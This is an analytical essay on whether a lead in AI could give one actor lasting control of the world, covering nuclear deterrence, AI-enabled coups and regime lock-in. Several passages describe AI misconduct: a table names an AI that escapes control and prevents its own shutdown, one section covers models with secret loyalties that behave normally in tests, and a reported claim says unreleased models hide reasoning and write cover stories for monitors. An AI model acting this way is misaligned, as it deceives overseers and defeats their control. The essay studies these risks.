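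A lead in AI could also be dangerous without bringing control of the world. An AI or its owner might be able to kill millions of people but not to rule the survivors. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Evidence that a lead would not bring a decisive advantage is therefore weak evidence that it would be harmless.

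### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country or company with AI ten times as capable as its rivals' would not necessarily have ten times their power. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing the nature of human existence, according to a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. To control the world, the leader in AI would have to use its advantage to do something that nuclear-armed states could not prevent or punish.

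In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence would let the leader in AI destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". He expects better sensors and targeting to greatly improve missile defence, and thinks robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers.

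Fearon disagrees in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He expects countermeasures to work, and the defender does have the easier job, because only a few of its weapons need to survive. One American Ohio-class submarine carries up to 20 missiles, most of which can carry several warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine.

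An attacker would have to be almost perfectly reliable to stop every warhead in a large arsenal. If a country has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, before launch or in flight, its chance of stopping all 300 is only about 5%, assuming the outcomes are independent. On average, three would get through. To be 95% sure of stopping them all, the attacker could have no more than about a 1 in 5,800 chance of missing each warhead. The country could make this harder by adding decoys and more warheads, which may be cheaper than adding interceptors. Aschenbrenner's robot factories are meant to reverse that difference in cost.

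The calculation assumes that each warhead fails separately. An attack on a country's command system might disable hundreds at once, which makes cyberattack a more plausible way to disarm it than shooting down missiles one by one. States have some protection against this. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, so cutting their communications would not necessarily disarm them. Such arrangements strengthen deterrence, but they also increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

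Time matters in this disagreement because quieter submarines and more mobile launchers take years to build. If a rival's AI made a century of military progress in a few months and kept it secret, the defender would have to rely on whatever it already had. If the progress took ten years and was partly visible, the defender could develop countermeasures in time. People's views of nuclear deterrence under superintelligence therefore depend on how fast they expect the takeoff to be, and on whether they think factories can speed up as much as research.

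In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale thinks a first strike becomes feasible only if AI both speeds up military research and makes large space infrastructure much cheaper, because the attacker would need huge constellations of satellites to find its targets. Rivals would almost certainly notice thousands of satellite launches, so they would have some warning. More accurate missiles could destroy weapons with fewer civilian deaths, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

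A leader would also have to trust its new weapons. It could test an interceptor or track one submarine in an exercise, but it could not rehearse disarming a great power all at once. Even a plan with a 95% chance of success would carry a one-in-twenty chance of losing several cities. Bostrom notes that governments rarely accept such gambles, while an AI with different goals might.

People who think a lead in AI could be decisive often cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which a few hundred Europeans brought down an empire. Participants in Grace's discussion pointed out that disease and many local rebels helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AGI could find human allies too. His reply is fair as a point about how small a conquering force can be, but the Aztecs had no weapon that could destroy Spain after a defeat.

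Nuclear deterrence creates a dilemma for those who want to win the race to AGI, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, but if it threatens deterrence, it gravely endangers international security whoever wins. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first-strike weapon might make states quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if no such weapon works.

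The most informative observation would be an exercise in which one navy continuously tracked all of another's missile submarines while the other did its best to hide them. If tracking repeatedly failed against new decoys and quieter submarines, that would support Fearon. Governments would probably keep either result secret, and an untested method of attacking command systems might leave no trace until someone used it. Outsiders may have to judge this link from satellite launches and interceptor production, which are easier to see.

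### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might dominate the world without defeating anyone's deterrent. The Modern War Institute article on AI and nuclear weapons considers a "wonder weapon", but also whether superintelligence could raise industrial productivity enough to transform the distribution of power. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* why they expect rapid industrial growth.

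They write that global human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are about equal, they expect overall research effort to grow much faster than it does now, enough to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect an industrial explosion to follow, as AI and robots build more factories and robots. If one country kept most of this growth at home, its economy could outgrow all the others combined.

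If a country starts with 25% of world output, its economy must grow 27-fold relative to the rest of the world's to reach 90%. If its economy grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world's by 3%, this would take about 14 years. If its economy doubled every year, it would take about five years. The country could reach that position without fighting a war, and could then afford far more weapons, satellites and AI systems than all its rivals combined.

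The leader would find it difficult to keep growing so much faster than others for so long. It would want to sell its products abroad, and buyers could learn from them. Until it found substitutes, it would also need materials that other countries control, such as the rare earths China refines. A private company would also risk losing its assets. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have them confiscated than to take over the world by theft.

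Economic dominance would not by itself give a leader control of the world. The United States made roughly half the world's manufactured goods just after the Second World War, and the Soviet Union still defied it. A leader with 90% of world output could put enormous pressure on a small nuclear power, but might be unable to make it disarm. The larger economy would help mostly by funding the satellites and interceptors that a successful first strike requires. A leader that outgrew its rivals would therefore face the same military problem, only later, unless the rivals decided they were better off accepting its terms.

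If one country were outgrowing the rest of the world, that would be easier to observe than a secret weapon. Its economy would grow several times faster than the others for years, and the gap would persist after its technology had begun to spread. AI has produced no such gap so far. If other countries' growth rates rose soon after the leader's, as happened when industrialisation spread in the nineteenth century, it would look much less likely that the leader could outgrow them all.

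### How long rivals would have

Rivals have more time to respond if AI is not yet speeding up its own development. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

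But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are compatible because, in Bostrom's formula, AI can supply much more research effort without speeding up progress if further gains become harder at the same rate. Without AI's help, progress might have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen a change that came after the October report, which a later measurement of the index could confirm.

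DeepMind's figures are evidence against a fast takeoff in 2026. They are weak evidence about what will happen when far fewer changes need a person, because human involvement may be the bottleneck for the whole process. If all changes were the same size, people took as long as before on the 88% they still took part in, and AI made the other 12% instantly, the work would go only about 1.14 times as fast. The possible speed-up rises steeply as the human share approaches zero.

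Computing power gives the United States a large advantage over China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, so it does not show each country's total computing power. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

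A 14-fold gap in chips would amount to about one year of progress if both countries had equally good algorithms and kept up the recent pace of growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Combined with the roughly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this increases effective training computation about 13.5-fold a year.

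An intelligence explosion could make the same gap matter more. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country with 14 times the computing power could run 14 times as many of them. Even if doubling their number sped up progress by only 41%, having 14 times as many would speed it up about 3.7 times. Kokotajlo's two cars would no longer be identical, because the leading car would be faster and its lead would grow in time as well as distance. Chips are therefore a better guide to whether an American lead would last than the present difference between the two countries' models.

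Chinese developers can narrow the gap with American ones through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

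Distillation requires access to the stronger model. A company that began an intelligence explosion could prevent rivals from distilling its best system by keeping it to itself, though it would lose the income from selling access. Withholding the system would make espionage more valuable. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but the country still needed uranium and reactors. A stolen AI model is a set of files that a thief can use as soon as it has enough suitable chips.

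Even a rival that stole a complete copy of the leader's model would not catch up at once. With a fourteenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a fourteenth as many copies at the same speed, and the stolen model would soon be out of date if the leader kept improving its own. At today's pace of progress, one theft a year might be enough to keep the rival close. If progress were ten times as fast, the rival would need to steal a new model about every five weeks to stay as close.

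Human decisions may be the slowest part of any response. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People cannot think or negotiate with allies ten times as fast. AI advisers might help, but whoever leads in AI would have better ones. Governments could decide in advance how to react, as some supporters of sabotage propose, if they could agree on what counts as a dangerous lead.

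The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, thinks much of the danger comes from the long and ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when rivals may misjudge one another. A state may attack because it wrongly believes it has lost, or do nothing because it wrongly believes it has years left. The present lag between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to which mistake is more likely, because it mostly measures how quickly companies can match products already on sale.

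A better test would be how long rivals take to match a model that its developer has kept secret. If they repeatedly did so within a few months, without access to its outputs, a leader would have little time to make its advantage permanent. If the delay grew with each generation of models while research sped up, rivals would have good reason to worry even before anyone had built a superintelligence.

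## Who would decide, and could it be undone?

A country that won the race to superintelligence, as people often say one might, would still consist of millions of people who disagree with one another. The United States has about 340 million inhabitants, and almost none of them would give orders to an American superintelligence. Those orders might come from a cabinet, a company's board or one person. Foreign governments might not care which, but who gave the orders could determine whether Americans still lived in a democracy.

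Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an exploratory research note, explains how a small group could come to decide for everybody. Whoever builds AGI has to choose whom it obeys when its written rules are unclear, and who may change those rules. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could check it. The board could still give power away, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

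### Four possible holders of power

| Holder | How it could come to power | Who could remove it | How that check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's leadership | It builds AGI first and decides whom the AGI obeys | The board, the shareholders or the government | The leaders outwit or ignore the board, and the government acts too late |
| A head of government | He or she takes over the leading company or starts a national project | Courts, legislators, voters, the armed forces, or foreign states | AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might have refused orders |
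| A coalition of states | Governments pool their chips and run one project | The member states | One member secretly controls the AI, or the members collude |
| The AI itself | It escapes control, or people hand it power | Perhaps nobody | It prevents people from switching it off |

Forethought considers a company the least likely of the three human holders to end up ruling the world. The company's government starts with far more force, and can monitor the company and seize it. But a government that seized a company in a hurry would probably set up a national project without foreign partners. Other countries might then threaten war, or withhold parts for making chips, until they got access to the model.

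Outsiders would find it harder to put pressure on a coalition than on a single country, because the coalition could include the whole chip supply chain and many of the likely opponents. The main protection is that the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. Forethought adds that countries outside the coalition should receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, because they might otherwise steal the models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

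The note prefers a coalition of democracies to a worldwide democracy, partly because of how many people each would represent. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Counting this way makes sense if the aim is a variety of moral views, since the first 100 million people probably hold most of the views there are. But it measures fairness poorly, because the second step would give a say to more than 7 billion people.

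Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition, but that is still nearly a third of the people the coalition would rely on to resist a dictator.

### Ruling without other people's help

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

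If a coup needed all twenty of its commanders to obey, and each had a 90% chance of doing so, it would succeed only about 12% of the time. If one AI system directed all twenty units instead, its training might already have determined whether they would obey.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways AI could remove this check. One is to build AI workers that are openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems that follow the chain of command, and justify each replacement as saving money or protecting troops. Eventually the leader would control the whole institution without needing anyone's consent.

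AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A company's leader, or an engineer or spy with access to training, might create a model that behaves normally in tests but serves its secret master when it has the opportunity. If AI systems design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. An army might then deploy the latest model without knowing whom it serves.

Even if no AI system were disloyal, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems. They could put millions of copies to work on strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, while everyone else had only older models.

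Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt safeguards before anyone is powerful enough to ignore them. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. No single official should control all military AI. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and companies should protect the training process from their own senior staff as well as from outsiders. Several parts of government and society should have access to powerful systems, so that those who might resist a coup are not far weaker than those who attempt it. Even ambitious leaders have a reason to accept such rules now, because none of them knows who will gain control.

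The rule about obeying the law is the hardest to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may each claim that the law supports them. A military AI could stop and wait until they agreed, but it would then be useless against a coup that had already begun. If it instead decided which side was right, it would be exercising a political power that nobody had voted to give it.

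Solving alignment would not remove the danger of a coup, and could make one easier, because someone who wants to seize power needs AI that does what it is told. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate problem, and objects to the common view that everything depends on alignment.

The two dangers can also occur together. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a commenter pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI were misaligned, it could take the power for itself, so a dictator might rule only briefly.

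### One Western project or several

If several companies build powerful AI, their staff have both the skill and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger into one project would remove this check. The project would have no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the US government, and a president can pay much closer attention to one project than to ten.

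Merging Western AI companies into one project would stop them racing one another, and the project could spend more on security. But regulation could also slow the race, and competition sometimes improves safety, as when firms examine each other's products or publish research to look responsible.

The effect of a single American project on the race with China is unclear. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. If politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to pause at the crucial moment.

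Merging AI projects into one could also make security better or worse. A single project has fewer separate systems to protect, but it is a more valuable target, and a very large one could have more buildings and employees than the companies it replaced. Forethought suspects that merging would do more to keep models away from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have even more reason to do so.

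Forethought concludes, with little confidence, that one project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power. A well-designed project could let other companies adapt and sell its models, and its charter could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But its leaders could drop these policies once they were powerful enough, whereas a company can't end real competition just by deciding to.

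Several projects would offer less protection if they all answered to the same president, or if one of them pulled far ahead. The 2026 note addresses the second possibility, saying that taking a very fast and concentrated intelligence explosion seriously makes a project run by several governments more attractive. The two notes are compatible. Merging projects that could stay roughly level would remove a useful check, but if one is bound to outgrow the rest, it matters more who sits on its board.

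### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

A company can now have exclusive access to a powerful AI model by keeping it unreleased, without a merger or a plot. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released. Mills also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely.

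According to these sources, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think companies should stop training new ones. One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell outsiders products that draw on them for business, science and mathematics.

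These are good safety reasons for holding a model back, but doing so would give the companies the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. They would have the best AI researcher, hacker and strategist in the world, and the public might not know what it could do. Nothing in Mills's report suggests that anyone plans to use these models to seize power. But employees told her they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

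Internal use is also dangerous in itself. A model that is too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous to use to design its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

Companies could reduce the concentration of power without releasing such models to everyone. They could tell several governments and independent evaluators what their internal models can do, and give courts, legislatures and security researchers supervised access. This would be riskier than locking a model away completely, because every additional user could leak it, but much less risky than publishing it. It would also give outsiders a chance to notice a hidden loyalty.

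### How tyrannies have ended

A twelve-year dictatorship would be a disaster, but a permanent one would be much worse. Bostrom thought a singleton might be able to keep itself in power for ever. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why past totalitarian governments did not last longer.

Caplan attributes the fall of totalitarian regimes mainly to succession. Stalin never gave up power, but his successors were less ruthless, and Caplan writes on Econlib (2010) that Gorbachev's generation were too half-hearted to do what staying in power required. Contact with freer countries further weakened future leaders' commitment, because they could see that people there were richer and happier. But a regime that cut off such contact would fall behind its rivals. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma" and concludes that the great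 political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave no rivals to fall behind.

Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had put a 5% chance on a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. He admitted that this was guesswork. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, it would be about half a per cent per century. Someone who expects AGI soon, and thinks it would solve the problem of succession, should give a higher figure for this century.

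Death may matter less than Caplan thinks. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, such as coups and wars, though those might disappear too.

| What has ended or changed regimes | Example | Why it might stop working |
|---|---|---|
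| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Death and succession | Stalin's successors were less ruthless than he was | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| Technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant regime could control or halt invention |
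| Coups and revolutions | The Romanian army abandoned Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Loyal AI could replace human supporters |

### How AI could make a regime permanent

Most of the reasons in the table's last column come from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), first written in 2022, they argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not say that anyone will build them. They assume only AI of roughly human ability, and their argument has four main steps.

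1. **Store the values.** Writing preserves too little for later readers to know what an author would have thought about new problems. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about genetic engineering. A regime could instead store a whole digital mind that understands its values, and ask that mind about each new case.

2. **Prevent copying errors.** A computer can keep several copies of each piece of data and trust the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, the majority of three will be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With eleven copies, the figure is about once in 2 billion years. Copies in different places protect against fires and earthquakes, which could damage many at once.

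3. **Keep the enforcers loyal.** AI workers have to learn, and learning might change their goals. The regime could often reset them to a version it had already tested. When it faced a new problem, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the facts in different orders, and see whether they agreed. Other copies, which had learned less, could supervise those that had learned more.

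4. **Defeat every challenger.** Once it was dominant, the regime could watch for anyone who tried to build weapons of mass destruction, create a rival power or escape into space.

The surveillance in step 4 might be affordable. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so one AI guard per person would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, each guard would cost about $88 a year after thirty years.

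Natural disasters are a more serious threat over such long periods. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, the chance over a million years would be about 63%. The argument therefore requires an AI civilisation to be much tougher than ours. This is plausible because machines do not catch human diseases and, with nuclear power, could survive for years without sunlight.

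### Would such a regime really last?

A regime may be a group whose members distrust one another. Three people who seized power together might each fear that the other two would use the AI against them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such people could design AI systems to pursue a compromise among their goals, and give those systems the power to enforce it. That would solve the problem once the systems were working. Until then, the three would have to agree on who trained the AI and who checked the training, and one of them might cheat. Permanent rule is probably easiest to prevent before the systems are working.

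Drift in an AI's goals is harder to rule out. Those goals may be mixed up with everything else the AI knows, as people's values seem to be, so learning about a changed world could alter them. Voting among copies removes random errors but not a mistake that every copy makes for the same reason. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a regime with enough fear of drift could forbid philosophy and halt technological progress. This might work on Earth for millions of years, but a regime that stopped too early might lack the technology to leave before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

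The regime could also suffer a technical failure. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program accurately, but the program itself may be flawed. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about suppressing challengers, because one successful hack might spread through a highly centralised world. They are hopeful about alignment partly because a dominant regime would have no competitors, so it could use slow, thoroughly tested systems. But a group that won power in a race would probably have used fast, poorly understood systems, and would have to survive long enough to replace them.

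Some people doubt that any regime could gain lasting control of the world. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that a regime would have to dominate much of the world, eliminate external competition and internal resistance, and prevent political and social change. It regards each step as unlikely. If each had an independent 20% chance, all three would happen less than 1% of the time. But the same AI could help with every step. If domination had a 20% chance and made each of the later steps 70% likely, the chance of all three would be nearly 10%.

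Permanence also becomes more likely over time, because a world has many chances to enter a stable state but would rarely or never leave one. With a 0.1% chance of entering one each year, the world would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. This reasoning applies to stable democracies as well as tyrannies, so it gives no reason to expect tyranny in particular. It also assumes that such states are possible, and the evidence for that is mostly theoretical. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this century may be the most important in history, but he concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy".

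A regime can last without keeping the same values, as when a dynasty governs for centuries but changes its religion. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel counts values as locked in if there is an AGI singleton and its values do not change. The final *AGI and Lock-in* paper allows that values could also become fixed without a single ruler. This might happen if people no longer died, all the major technologies already existed, and AI could pursue any goal equally well, so that no set of values had a competitive advantage. Preventing a dictatorship would therefore not be enough to rule out lock-in.

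### Could a singleton stay open to revision?

An institution can resist all changes except those made in a few accepted ways, and Finnveden and colleagues mention voting and moral reflection as possible exceptions. The techniques that could preserve a tyrant's wishes could instead preserve a rule that elections take place every four years and that an incumbent who loses leaves office. AI soldiers might enforce that rule more reliably than people do. A society may even need to make some rules permanent to keep others changeable, because otherwise voters could abolish elections.

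This is compatible with Bostrom's definition. A singleton has to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, but it need not treat an election as a threat. It could even dissolve itself, as long as nobody could force it to. Dissolving it would still be dangerous if it was the only thing preventing a nuclear war or the release of a plague.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes that a coalition govern its AGI project under an explicitly temporary arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. The members would know much more by then, and could use AI to help design a better one. Intelsat began similarly in 1964, with interim agreements that its members replaced with permanent ones in 1973.

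Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robot carers. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But Forethought admits that fixed shares would become less and less fair as populations changed. The members would have to revise them at some point, and those with too large a share would then have a reason to refuse.

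An expiry date does little if the people who benefit from the arrangement can postpone it. They could cite an emergency to extend the arrangement by five years, and then do so again. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime need not be permanently stable from the start, since it could first secure its position for a few decades and then use that time to secure it for centuries. A temporary world government could become permanent in the same way, without anyone having planned it.

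A promise would not be enough to enforce the date, so the members could design the AI systems to stop obeying the interim board on that day unless a large majority of members had renewed its mandate. Giving several countries keys to the data centres, as Bostrom suggests, could stop the board from retraining the systems to ignore the deadline. Each member would also need its own experts, and AI advisers from a different developer, to check that the mechanism still worked. The members would have to set all of this up before the project became powerful, while each could still refuse to supply its chips.

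Sienicki and Sienicki test for permanent disempowerment by checking whether people still have a realistic way to take authority back. That test suits any such design. A coalition could apply it to itself by rehearsing a transfer of power every few years. It would suspend the board's authority for a week, run essential services under other control, and see whether the systems complied. If they didn't, the members would have a reason to stop while they still could. Compliance would be only modest evidence that authority could be taken back, because a disloyal system might cooperate until a transfer was real.
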